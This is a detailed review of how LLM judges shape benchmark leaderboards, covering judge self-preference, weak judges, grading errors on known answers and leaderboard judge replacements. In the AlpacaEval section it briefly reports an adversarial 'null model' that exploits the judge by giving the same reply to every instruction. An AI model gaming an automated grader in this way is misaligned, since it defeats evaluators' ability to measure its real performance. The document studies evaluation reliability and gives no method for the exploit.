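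Harfi and colleagues attribute the shrinking lead to a mild preference for familiar style and treat the smaller margins as the more cautious estimate. The experiment can't establish which margin is most accurate. People who graded 18 Recovery answers agreed with GPT-5.4 on a respectable 13 of them, but nobody compared people with the other two judges. All three judges also applied criteria that GPT-5.4 had written. If those criteria favor GPT-5.5, changing the judge does not remove that advantage.

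Self-preference doesn't appear everywhere. *Omni2Web* (2026), a benchmark of audiovisual website development, used three judges from different developers to score the same output from six models. Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked first with all three. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the benchmark's usual judge, scored itself 4.7 points lower than the other judges did, and scored Gemini 3.5 Flash 1.4 points higher. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked the models in the same order as Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5.5 reversed one of the 15 pairs of models.

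### Weaker judges that kept the order

A judge weaker than the models it grades does not always change their ranking. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) introduces BusinessCaseBench, built from 615 business-school questions. The judge decides whether an answer meets each item on a checklist drawn from the instructor's solution. Three small judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, graded the same answers from three stronger models.

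All three judges put Claude Sonnet 4.6 first, GPT-5.4 second and Gemini 3 Flash third, so GPT-5-mini ranked a competitor's model above its own developer's, and Gemini 2.5 Flash put a Gemini model last. The judges agreed much less on single questions, with an average tau of about 0.56 and identical rankings on only 35% of questions. Most of these differences cancelled out over the 615 questions, as random errors would.

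The result is good evidence against large, systematic errors in these three judges, but weaker evidence about closely matched models. Three contestants make only three pairs, and two of those include Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 81.6% against 87.2% and 88.4% for the others. The confidence intervals of the top two overlap, so although the judges agreed on their order for this set of questions, another set might well reverse it.

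Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues also report that the judges' scores for the three models correlate at 0.999 or more, and take this to mean that the judges agree on how far apart the models are, but correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps. If one judge gives scores of 80, 86 and 88 and another gives 84, 87 and 88, the correlation is perfect even though the second judge's gaps are half as large. The same problem appears in the MindEval results, where four judges agreed on the order but differed ninefold on the winner's lead.

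The researchers later added Claude Fable 5, which they describe as substantially larger than earlier public models, and it scored 88.0%, level with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They suggest that its training emphasised software engineering rather than business analysis. It is also possible that Fable 5 gave better analyses, but the checklist didn't cover what made them better or the small judge didn't notice. The judge swap included only the original three contestants, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

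In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) ran a larger test of the same kind. Five small or mid-sized judges rescored the answers of 53 model configurations (each a model with a particular setting for how long it reasons) on 820 problems. Most problems have grading criteria that include the correct result, such as a side length of 12 metres, so the judge doesn't have to solve the problem. The judges' rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.996. Some judges graded more leniently than others, by up to 8.2 percentage points, but being equally lenient to every model doesn't change the ranking, and the benchmark's scoring model subtracts the difference.

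Such a high correlation is easier to reach in a wide field, and this one runs from small models without reasoning to frontier models. Even so, using one judge instead of all five shifts a configuration's score by about 0.13 on average, on a scale where the whole field spans about 3. Most of the published confidence intervals extend only about 0.05 on each side, so the choice of judge can move a score outside its interval. It can also move a configuration by up to three places, which matters little around 30th place but can decide which one ranks first.

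*Pander Score* (2026), which measures how far models defer to a user's beliefs, shows a milder loss. When Claude Sonnet 5 replaced the original judges on a sample of the prompts, no pair of models with a statistically significant difference switched order. But some pairs were no longer significantly different on one of the two kinds of prompt, which would be consistent with the swap making models harder to tell apart without changing their order.

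The weak judges that preserved the ranking all had criteria or solutions to check answers against. On BusinessCaseBench and GIM, experts had written these. On MindEval, Llama 3.3 70B had detailed clinical criteria and matched the order of much stronger judges. On MT-Bench, the same Llama model had little more than a general instruction to mark the answer, and it chose a different winner from the panel's. These benchmarks differ in many other ways, and none of these studies tested the same weak judge on the same answers with and without criteria. Criteria were also not always enough, since Qwen 2.5 7B had them on MindEval and still got the winner wrong.

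### What agreement between judges can show

If two judges disagree about a pair of models, at least one of them is wrong. But the rate of agreement does not measure how often both are right, because judges can also agree by making the same mistake.

Suppose two judges each pick the better of two answers 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on 68% of prompts, and when they agree they are right 94% of the time. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every prompt but are right only 80% of the time, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a verdict is correct. Judges trained on similar text, with a similar bias toward long or confident answers, are likely to fall between these two cases.

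Pooling judges does not remove an error that they share. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method, since a bias common to all five judges becomes part of the average they use as the reference. Weighting the judges by sensitivity, as Xu, Tan and colleagues do, does not remove a shared error either. In their ranking of more than 40 models, the weights left the first two in place and only swapped the third and fourth, two versions of Kimi K2 with almost identical intervals. The order would be just as stable if most of the judges shared a preference for the leaders' style.

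A swap is most informative when the judges have different developers and different levels of ability, and when people have graded some of the same answers. The human checks in these studies are small. For BusinessCaseBench, three people with business-school grading experience each marked the same ten answers without seeing the automatic marks. The correlation between their marks and the judge's was 0.54, and the graders often disagreed with one another.

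## Checks against known answers: when judge errors hide real differences

When a problem has a known answer, researchers can find a judge's mistakes without relying on a second judge or a human vote. They can also count the mistakes for each contestant and work out what they do to its score:

judge's score = true score + share of answers wrongly accepted − share of answers wrongly rejected

If the judge wrongly rejects 6 of a contestant's 100 answers and wrongly accepts 2, the contestant's score is 4 percentage points too low. Equal numbers of mistakes in each direction leave the score unchanged.

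Checks against known answers give the cleanest evidence about judges, because they don't depend on voters' tastes or the choice of anchor. Many of these tests measure only the judge's accuracy on single comparisons. In *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), for example, GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing on hard pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The effect on a ranking also depends on how the judge's errors are spread among the ranked models.

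### One set of answers, two different leaders

In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) first cleaned Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems, because a faulty problem can make a good answer look wrong. One problem required the perimeter of a figure that was missing. GPT-5 replied with a request for the figure, and the judge marked this reply wrong.

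A mathematician read all the problems twice, edited 647 and tagged 247 as unsuitable for a judge that only compares final answers. Most of these asked for a proof or an estimate, or depended on an image. Removing the tagged problems left 4,181, which five leading models answered.

Two judges then marked the same answers against the correct ones. One was Omni-Judge, a low-cost model that the Omni-MATH team had trained for this job. The other was GPT-5 mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5.

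| Contestant | Score from GPT-5 mini | Score from Omni-Judge | Difference | Difference on the hardest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9% | 83.4% | −6.5 | −12.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9% | 87.0% | +0.1 | +3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 83.5% | −1.1 | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 83.0% | 77.5% | −5.5 | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 74.9% | −4.4 | −6.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro comes first with GPT-5 mini as the judge and third with Omni-Judge. With either judge, the confidence intervals of Gemini and Kimi don't overlap, so both results look statistically clear even though they contradict each other. Gemini's 5.4-point lead over GPT-5 disappears with Omni-Judge.

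To find out which judge was at fault, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. They set aside 14 cases where the problem or its reference answer was faulty. In the rest, they found Omni-Judge wrong 81 times and GPT-5 mini wrong 3 times. The paper's figure of 96.4% is Omni-Judge's share of those 84 errors. Most of Omni-Judge's errors came from misjudging whether two expressions were equal. For example, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 when the reference answer was the equivalent 1/2 + √93/6.

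Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, but this changed GPT-5's score by only 1.1 points. Omni-Judge must therefore have rejected about 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected. Its mistakes mostly cancelled out on GPT-5's answers but apparently not on Gemini's, and unequal error rates like these can reverse a ranking. But the mathematicians audited only GPT-5's answers, so the explanation for Gemini's drop is an inference. They also didn't check answers on which the judges agreed, and both judges could be wrong about some of those.

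Ballon and colleagues conclude that judge error hid differences between models well before the models exhausted the benchmark. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically alike and close to the highest achievable score, and stagnated when they are alike but still below that ceiling. Noise in the marking may cause stagnation. The tie between Gemini and GPT-5 at about 83% looks like stagnation, since GPT-5 mini separated them easily.

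But the paper goes too far in saying that Omni-Judge can't differentiate the models' abilities. Omni-Judge put eight of the ten pairs of models in the same order as GPT-5 mini, and its scores span 12.1 points, compared with 10.6 for GPT-5 mini. Its errors changed the order at the top of the ranking more than they narrowed the spread of scores.

A judge does not necessarily fail once the contestants are smarter than it is, although the title suggests that it does. GPT-5 mini is a weaker model than GPT-5, yet it made few mistakes in the audit. When a judge is given the correct answer, it mainly needs enough algebra to recognise that answer in another form.

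A judge can also make errors because the reference answer is wrong or incomplete. One problem was to find all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference listed four pairs, while GPT-5 correctly described an infinite family that includes (9, 2). GPT-5 mini, the judge, followed the reference and marked GPT-5's answer wrong. Of the 14 faulty cases in the audit, 11 had a wrong or incomplete reference answer.

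### Proofs and lenient judges

A proof has no final answer to match, so researchers compare the judge's marks with those of mathematicians. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) did this for 14 public models on 60 olympiad-style problems. The models' average marks from an automatic grader correlated with those from human experts at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Even with such strong agreement across a broad field, the grader can still put the top models in the wrong order. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) notes that automatic and human marks had diverged for Google's Deep Think models on this benchmark, although they agreed closely in its own runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

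Judges made larger errors on university-level proofs. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking five models' proofs for 272 problems. Seven judges marked the same proofs using rubrics that the experts had refined. The experts passed 86.4% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs and 76.8% of GPT-5 Pro's, a lead of 9.6 percentage points.

Llama 4 Maverick, the most lenient judge, passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. Even if it accepted every good proof, it must also have accepted about 70% of the bad ones. If it was equally lenient to all five contestants, the two-rate formula implies that it shrank the gaps between them to at most 30% of their true size. Gemini's lead over GPT-5 Pro would then be less than 3 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 272 problems.

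Stronger judges were lenient too. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.5 inflated the average mark by up to 0.18 and DeepSeek-V3 by up to 0.20, compared with up to 0.36 for Llama. Inflation of this size tends to help weak contestants most, because strong ones are already close to the maximum mark. Gemini's average mark from the experts was 0.91, so a lenient judge could raise it by at most 0.09.

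On research-level mathematics, *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) found that Qwen3-235B gave most solutions close to 10 out of 10, which left little to rank them by. The much smaller GPT-OSS 20B used most of the scale, so a larger judge doesn't always spread scores more widely.

Better instructions and a reference solution can make up for a judge's lack of ability. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) combined several specialised prompts and got Qwen3.5-35B to judge olympiad proofs as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) concludes that pass-or-fail marking doesn't need a strong model when the judge has a reference solution. Both results concern accuracy on single proofs, so they don't show whether these judges would rank the best models correctly.

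### When a jury divides

Using a panel of judges instead of a single judge can expose possible errors, because the judges may disagree. COMPOSITE-STEM, a benchmark by Waters, Nuzzi and Looram (2026), has 70 expert-written science and mathematics tasks. For half of them, a program checks the response against an exact answer. For nearly all the others, five openly available models decide by majority vote whether the response meets each of the expert's criteria. All five, including Llama 3.3 70B from 2024, are probably weaker than the best models being ranked.

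| Contestant | Tasks solved | Unanimous votes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.4% | 79 of 110 (72%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.6% | 48 of 85 (56%) |
| Grok 4.20 beta | 5.7% | 87 of 97 (90%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.3% | 79 of 93 (85%) |

The five judges were unanimous on 65% of votes about the two stronger models and 87% of votes about the two weaker ones. Waters and colleagues attribute the difference to borderline answers. The weaker models often gave plainly wrong answers that every judge rejected, while the stronger ones more often gave answers near the pass mark.

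Weak judges could produce much the same numbers. If every answer is clearly right or wrong and each judge errs independently, an error rate of just under 3% per judge would make 87% of votes unanimous, and a rate of about 8% would make 65% unanimous. The split votes could therefore mean that the judges made more mistakes on answers from better models.

The detailed votes slightly support the borderline explanation. Claude solved more tasks than Gemini, but its answers divided the jury less. Among answers that passed by at least four votes to one, one judge objected to 6 of Claude's 36 and 14 of Gemini's 27. If judges had more trouble with stronger models, Claude's answers should have divided them at least as much as Gemini's did. But the numbers are small, and some judges may have found Gemini's style hard to follow. Experts could test the explanation more directly by re-marking the answers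 that split the jury.

With five independent judges that each err 8% of the time, the majority is wrong on fewer than 1% of clear-cut answers. Only mistakes the judges share would be likely to change the order at the top, where Claude led Gemini by two tasks.

### Executive decisions

Business decisions rarely have one right answer, so the reference here too is expert judgment. For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had 47 professionals write 413 questions based on real cases, such as whether a German grocery chain should expand into Italy. Each question has a checklist of five to ten things a good answer should contain. Two experts independently marked every answer from six models against the checklist and on a general 1-to-5 rubric, and also ranked the answers by preference. The marking took more than 4,000 hours.

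One language model, DeepSeek v4-Pro, then marked the whole set in the same way:

| Contestant | Rubric: experts | Rubric: judge | Checklist: experts | Checklist: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
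| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

The judge and the experts rank the six models in the same order on both measures, but the judge puts wider gaps between them. The distance from first to last is 1.10 rubric points for the experts and 1.82 for the judge. On the checklist, Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 by 3.5 percentage points according to the experts and 9.9 according to the judge.

Arnal and colleagues treat the judge's wider gaps between models as a fault, since the judge overrated the best models on the rubric and underrated the worst. Some of the difference in the gaps may also come from the experts, because careless marks on a checklist pull the scores of strong and weak models closer together. The paper concludes that human evaluation is still unmatched for such tasks, but for ranking alone, its results are more favourable to the judge than that conclusion suggests. On single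 questions, the judge's ranking of the six answers agreed better with an individual expert's (tau of 0.47 to 0.51) than two experts' rankings agreed with each other (0.34 to 0.43).

The judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, is probably weaker than Fable 5, and it still ranked Fable 5 correctly. But this is only one judge, and the ranking was easy to reproduce. The experts' rubric marks separated every pair of adjacent models in the ranking with a p-value of about one in a million or less, so no two of the six models were close rivals. The judge also had the experts' checklists to work from.

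### Predicting results on harder problems

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests most directly whether judges fall behind better models. The researchers took easy problems that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved. They showed a judge two correct solutions to the same problem and asked which came from the more capable model. They used these choices and the earlier models' known abilities to predict each new model's ability, then measured its actual ability on harder problems with known answers.

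For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the judge's predictions had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for assuming that each new model was as able as the average earlier one. The predictions also didn't get worse as the new models moved further ahead of the best earlier model. A judge ceiling should have made them worse, although the study measured the distance from the earlier models, not from the judge.

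The predictions were still too rough to rank the top models reliably. Even in coding, where the judge did best, its typical error was about 0.4 on the study's ability scale, while the two best models of early 2026 were only about 0.2 apart. Some of the error may have affected all the models equally, which would not have changed their order.

The method failed in mathematics in early 2025, when the first openly available reasoning models arrived. These models write out long chains of working before they answer. Judges from late 2024 underrated five of them by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The eight models tested from that period spanned only about 1.9 units, so the error was large enough to reverse their order. The mean squared error was 6.20 for the five reasoning models and 0.24 for the other three. Hiding the working from the judge reduced the 6.20 to 3.37, so the unfamiliar text may have caused part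 of the error, but the judge still badly underrated the reasoning models with their working hidden.

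## How leaderboards have replaced their judges

Judges from late 2024 badly underrated the reasoning models of early 2025, and an operator whose judge has that problem can replace it. Since 2023, operators or the researchers who use the benchmarks have changed the judge on all four benchmarks introduced at the start. Other things often changed at the same time.

| Change | Judge | Anchor | Prompts |
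|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 1 to 2, January 2024 | GPT-4 → GPT-4 Turbo | text-davinci-003 → GPT-4 Turbo | same 805 |
| AlpacaEval length control, March 2024 | same | same | same |
| Arena-Hard 0.1 to 2.0, spring 2025 | GPT-4 Turbo → Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1 | GPT-4 (0314) → o3-mini | new |
| MT-Bench, in research use by 2025 | GPT-4 → GPT-4 Turbo and others | none | same 80, some with rechecked reference answers |
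| WildBench score, by September 2025 | GPT-4 Turbo → GPT-4o | none | same 1,024 |

The two full version changes, at AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, replaced the judge and the anchor at the same time. If scores spread out again after such a change, the new judge may have contributed little to the spread.

### AlpacaEval

The first version of AlpacaEval came out in May 2023, with GPT-4 as the judge and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, as the anchor. The *AlpacaEval* page on PyPI lists win rates of 95.3% for GPT-4, 88.4% for Claude and 86.1% for ChatGPT. In September 2023 Xwin-LM (2023), a project that trained Meta's Llama 2 further, announced that its 70-billion-parameter model was the first to pass GPT-4, with 95.57%.

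That lead was less than 0.3 points, and GPT-4's score had a standard error of 0.7, so the result was no evidence that the new model was better. Even a flawless model could have beaten GPT-4 by only 4.7 points. This score ceiling was mainly due to the weak anchor.

Version 2 followed on 3 January 2024. The operators wanted a harder benchmark that reflected the state of the art, so they made GPT-4 Turbo the anchor. They also made it the judge, describing it as better and about half the price. They told the judge to output a single token instead of a ranking and replaced its yes-or-no preference with a probability. Only the 805 instructions stayed the same.

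The operators' own tests give little support to the claim that the new judge, GPT-4 Turbo, was better. On about 650 instructions, GPT-4 matched the majority of human raters 69.2% of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo matched them 68.1% of the time, in a setup slightly different from the final one. GPT-4 Turbo was clearly cheaper, at $5.50 per thousand comparisons instead of $13.60.

The operators kept the old leaderboard next to the new one and computed scores for important models under both. Users can still switch back to version 1 with a single setting.

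Length control arrived on 12 March 2024 and is listed under version 0.6 in the project's change log, tatsu-lab's *Releases*. The software recalculates scores from stored verdicts, so no new verdicts were needed. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.93 to 0.98, a large improvement for a change that did not alter the judge, the anchor or the prompts.

The operators also tried changing only the judge. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large each ranked a small group of models in the same order, and Claude 3 Opus placed GPT-4 Turbo above itself. With so few models, the test gives little evidence about whether judges would agree on closely matched ones.

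AlpacaEval's 2023 judge is still in use. EvalScope's *alpaca eval*, a documentation page for a testing toolkit, lists the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo as the default judge. It also notes that the toolkit doesn't support length control, so its scores are comparable only with AlpacaEval's raw win rates. High scores on this benchmark also need care because, according to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the top entry in the leaderboard data is an adversarial "null model", a program that exploits the judge by giving the same reply to every instruction.

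### MT-Bench

LMSYS introduced MT-Bench on 22 June 2023 with GPT-4 as its judge. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) reported scores of 8.99 out of 10 for GPT-4 and 7.94 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Chiang and colleagues report that OpenAI automatically moved its GPT-4 service from version 0314 to version 0613 on 27 June. After that, anyone who requested the judge simply as "GPT-4" got a different model.

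The two versions performed differently as contestants on Arena-Hard, where version 0314, the anchor, scores 50.0 and version 0613 scores 37.9. After a correction for length and formatting, the scores are 50.0 and 49.7, so most of the gap came from style. An update under the same name can therefore change a model's behaviour a good deal, though these scores don't measure how the two versions differ as judges.

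Researchers later chose their own replacement judges. In August 2024, *Instruct-SkillMix* still used GPT-4 (0613) as its judge. A year later, *RLBFF* used GPT-4 Turbo, with human-checked reference answers for the code, mathematics and reasoning questions. The AI company Inflection had reported in 2024 that some of the original reference answers were faulty.

Replacing the judge does not fix a faulty reference answer, because the new judge may well follow it and mark a correct reply wrong, as GPT-5 mini did in the mathematics audit described earlier. Each reply counts for 1/160 of the final score. A wrong reference that takes 8 marks off a good reply therefore lowers the final score by 0.05, and half a dozen such errors would lower it by more than the typical gap between today's leaders.

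GPT-4o is newer and stronger than GPT-4, scoring 79.2 on Arena-Hard's first version against 50.0 for GPT-4 (0314). But *RLBFF* gives GPT-4o an MT-Bench score of 8.74, which is lower than the 8.99 that GPT-4 received in 2023. The two MT-Bench scores come from different judges with different reference answers. Readers can't tell this from the scores alone, so they could mistake the difference for a decline if they put both on one chart.

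### Arena-Hard

When LMSYS launched Arena-Hard in April 2024, it listed "frequent updates" among the benchmark's advantages. By 14 November 2024, in the last full table on the project's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page before version 2, OpenAI's o1-mini had reached 92.0 and o1-preview 90.4. (The 0.79 quoted for o1-mini earlier is its average verdict on the judge's scale, while 92.0 is an estimated win rate.)

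The top scores were approaching the benchmark's maximum, but it could still separate some of the leaders. The confidence intervals of the two o1 models overlap, and both lie well above those of the next three models, which all score about 85.

The same page also shows that a change of scoring can reorder the models even when the judge, anchor and prompts stay the same. Correcting for length and formatting lowers o1-mini's score from 92.0 to 79.3 and moves it from first place to fourth, while the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet takes the lead with 86.4.

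Version 2 of Arena-Hard-Auto probably dates from late April 2025. The file history of lmarena-ai's *arena-hard-viewer* has an entry named "v2.0 release", and the project's *Arena-Hard-Auto* collection is dated 24 April 2025. Version 2 has 500 new hard prompts, split almost evenly between coding and mathematics, and 250 creative-writing prompts. The anchor for the hard prompts is o3-mini, a reasoning model.

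The leaderboard also has two judges. Yorke notes that the documentation names Gemini 2.5, with a correction for style, as the official judge and GPT-4.1 as an alternative. But the code Yorke ran defaults to GPT-4.1, so a user who changes no settings gets scores from the alternative judge.

The choice of judge affects the ranking. According to *RLBFF*, the seven models that GPT-4.1 rated highest all came from OpenAI, its own developer. GPT-4.1 placed Gemini 2.5 Pro only slightly above GPT-4.1 mini, although human voters on Chatbot Arena ranked those two 1st and 34th in September 2025. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, it rated two OpenAI models above itself. The disagreement between GPT-4.1 and the human voters is large enough to suggest that GPT-4.1 favours OpenAI's models, even though a benchmark of coding and mathematics can reasonably rank models differently from a general vote.

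#### How much of the reset came from the judge

Version 2 scores are on a very different scale from version 1 scores. The May 2024 release of GPT-4o scored 79.2 on version 1, but it scored 12.2 on version 2 in *RLBFF*'s tests, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

A stronger anchor alone could account for most of that fall. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a win rate p corresponds to a lead of ln(p / (1 − p)) over the anchor. That is 2.44 for o1-mini and 1.34 for GPT-4o on version 1, so GPT-4o trails o1-mini by 1.10 and should beat it about 25% of the time. The same conversion for other leading models gives the scores they could expect on version 1 if o1-mini had been the anchor:

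| Contestant | Anchor: GPT-4 (0314) | Anchor: o1-mini (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 92.0 | 50 |
| o1-preview | 90.4 | 45 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 85.2 | 33 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 79.2 | 25 |

Converting the scores to a stronger anchor roughly doubles the gap between first and last place, from about 13 points to 25, with the same judge and prompts. The conversion adds no new comparisons, so the confidence intervals widen too. Running new comparisons against the stronger anchor would narrow them without requiring a new judge.

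Yorke's experiment on version 2 varied the judge while holding the prompts, answers and anchor fixed. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed GPT-4.1 mini's score by 0.2 points, and replacing it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the score by 4.0. Individual verdicts changed much more. With Gemini as the judge, 38.3% of prompts had a different outcome, about twice as many as when GPT-4.1 judged the same answers again. Telling GPT-4.1 to give only a verdict, with no reasoning first, lowered the score by 4.1 points, about as much as switching to Claude.

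A four-point shift can move a model several places, but it is small next to GPT-4o's 67-point fall. But Yorke tested only one contestant, which was about level with the anchor, so the result can't show how much a new judge would widen the gaps between the best models' scores.

#### After the reset

Version 2 used new prompts, so the stored version 1 answers could not be reused and every model had to answer again. Stanford AIMS Lab lists 72 models under version 1, while Yorke's ranking from published version 2 verdicts has 28. Models that dropped out between the versions have no score on the new scale.

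Scores on the new version have also been climbing toward the maximum. LLM Stats' *Arena-Hard v2* collects results for 16 models, led by Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash with 86.2%. The models' developers reported all of these scores and may not all have used the same judge, so the order of the top few means little. Still, scores this high suggest that o3-mini is becoming a weak baseline, as GPT-4 did before it.

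LLM Stats also credits version 2 with a 98.6% correlation with human rankings, but the paper it cites appeared in June 2024, ten months before version 2 existed. That paper's result doesn't validate version 2, which uses a different judge, anchor and set of prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested the newer version and found only moderate agreement with human voters.

### WildBench

WildBench's change of judge came with the fewest other changes. In August 2024, *Instruct-SkillMix* still used the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and anchor. By September 2025, according to *RLBFF*, GPT-4o was the default judge for the WildBench score that rates each answer separately, without an anchor. Scores nearing the maximum are unlikely to have been the reason, since the leader in September 2024 had only 59.3 on a scale that runs to 100.

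That leader was GPT-4o itself. Its score of 59.3 on the September 2024 leaderboard of Lin and colleagues reappears a year later in *RLBFF* and *DRIFT* (2025), with the same results in every category, so both papers must have compared their new models with a stored score. *DRIFT* reports a nearly identical 59.27 for a 14-billion-parameter model its researchers trained. That comparison is fair only if the same version of the same judge produced both scores.

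The WildBench leaderboard also has a rating that combines the judge's verdicts with human ratings from Chatbot Arena. In *DRIFT*'s table, the same 14-billion-parameter model is second to GPT-4o on the judge's score but eighth on this combined rating. Tying a leaderboard to human ratings makes it less sensitive to a change of judge, but it is then no longer an independent check on those ratings.

### What a replacement does to a trend line

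People use leaderboards to follow progress over time as well as to compare current models. Suppose that three generations of models, A, B and C, truly beat a fixed anchor on 60%, 70% and 80% of prompts. The old judge falls further behind with each generation and picks the wrong winner in 10% of A's comparisons, 20% of B's and 30% of C's. A new judge is wrong in 5% of comparisons for all three. The random-error formula from the section on theory then gives these scores:

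| Model | True win rate | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 58% | 59% |
| B | 70% | 62% | 68% |
| C | 80% | 62% | 77% |

Each generation improved by the same ten points. If the leaderboard keeps the old judge, it shows scores of 58, 62 and 62, and progress seems to have stopped. If it switches judges just before C arrives and leaves the older scores alone, it shows 58, 62 and 77, and C's gain looks nearly four times as large as the previous one. Only the new judge's scores for all three models, 59, 68 and 77, show steady progress.

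A new anchor can create the opposite illusion, that models have become worse. If the operators also adopt an anchor as good as C, C scores 50%, lower than A scored two generations earlier. This is why GPT-4o can score 79.2 on one version of Arena-Hard and 12.2 on the next without having changed.

Keeping a weak anchor for too long can also make steady progress look like a plateau, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

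### Keeping scores comparable

The most reliable remedy is to have the new judge grade the old models' stored answers. This is also fairly cheap: LMSYS put the cost of an Arena-Hard evaluation at $25 per model in 2024, so grading all 72 models of version 1 would have cost about $1,800 for 72,000 verdicts. But this works only if the prompts stay the same. If an operator wants new prompts too, the older models must answer them, and some may no longer be available.

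Re-judging can also separate the effects of each change. An operator can first run the new judge on the old prompts with the old anchor, then replace the anchor, and finally replace the prompts. Each step requires another round of judging, but the operator would then know how much of a wider spread is due to the judge.

The usual alternative is an overlap period of a few months in which both judges score every new model. The operator uses those scores to link the two scales, and judging costs twice as much during this period. In the example above, however, the new judge raises A's score by 1 point, B's by 6 and C's by 15. If B were the only model scored by both judges, the operator would add 6 points to every old score, leaving A's too high and C's too low. The overlap has to include models of every strength, especially the best ones, because the two judges' scores probably differ most for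 those.

Changing only the anchor requires less work. AlpacaEval's length-control regression can also predict a model's win rate against an anchor it hasn't been compared with, much like the conversion to o1-mini above. These predictions are least precise for models that beat the old anchor almost every time, and those are usually the models people care about most.

Operators can also avoid unplanned changes by specifying an exact version of the judge. AlpacaEval 0.6.2 includes a bug fix labelled as a return to the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo, so AlpacaEval had apparently been using a different version. The risk varies by model. When Yorke ran GPT-4.1 in May and August 2026 without specifying a version, about 19% of the outcomes changed, no more than when Yorke reran the same fixed version on the same day.

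Scores can change even when the judge stays the same. Arena-Hard's style correction is calculated from all the verdicts stored on the user's computer, so the same answers and verdicts can produce different scores on different computers. *RLBFF* reports that the official leaderboard gave DeepSeek-R1 58.0 and QwQ-32B 43.5, while the recommended script gave them 50.1 and 35.6 on another machine. The gap between the two models was 14.5 points both times, but anyone who compared a new local score with the official table would have been about 8 points off. The uncorrected scores were the same everywhere. Operators could prevent this problem by publishing fixed correction values with each version.

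Developers eventually retire the models that leaderboards use as fixed judges. After OpenAI moved its GPT-4 service to a newer version, Chatbot Arena stopped offering version 0314 as a contestant. Chiang and colleagues later brought it back and collected about 1,000 new votes, but only because OpenAI still supplied it. Once a developer withdraws a judge, nobody can add another model to the old table on equal terms, and the operator has to re-judge every model or start again. Openly available weights avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy of the judge, but that copy will still fall further behind the models it ranks.

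### Trained judges and newer models' answers

Retraining an old judge is another way to keep it up to date. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well small models trained as judges evaluate answers from newer and stronger models.

Researchers sorted nine models into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. For each problem, they paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model, so there was always a correct verdict. They then trained three judges, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, on one group's answers and tested them on both groups. They trained each judge with three different methods, for nine combinations.

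All nine judges trained on the weak group's answers did worse on the strong group's, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Retraining on the strong group's answers raised every judge's accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

Judges do best on the kind of answer they trained on, so much of the loss in accuracy seems to come from outdated training rather than from harder material. Of the nine judges trained on strong answers, eight were more accurate on strong answers than on weak ones. The results mostly contradict the simpler explanation that strong models make subtler mistakes, which any judge would find harder to spot.

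Retraining also caused little loss of accuracy on older models. On the weak group's answers, the retrained judges scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the judges they replaced. An operator could therefore re-judge a whole leaderboard with an updated judge without losing much accuracy on its older entries. Continuing to train the existing judge on newer answers achieved nearly all of the benefit of retraining for two of the three models and about half for the third.

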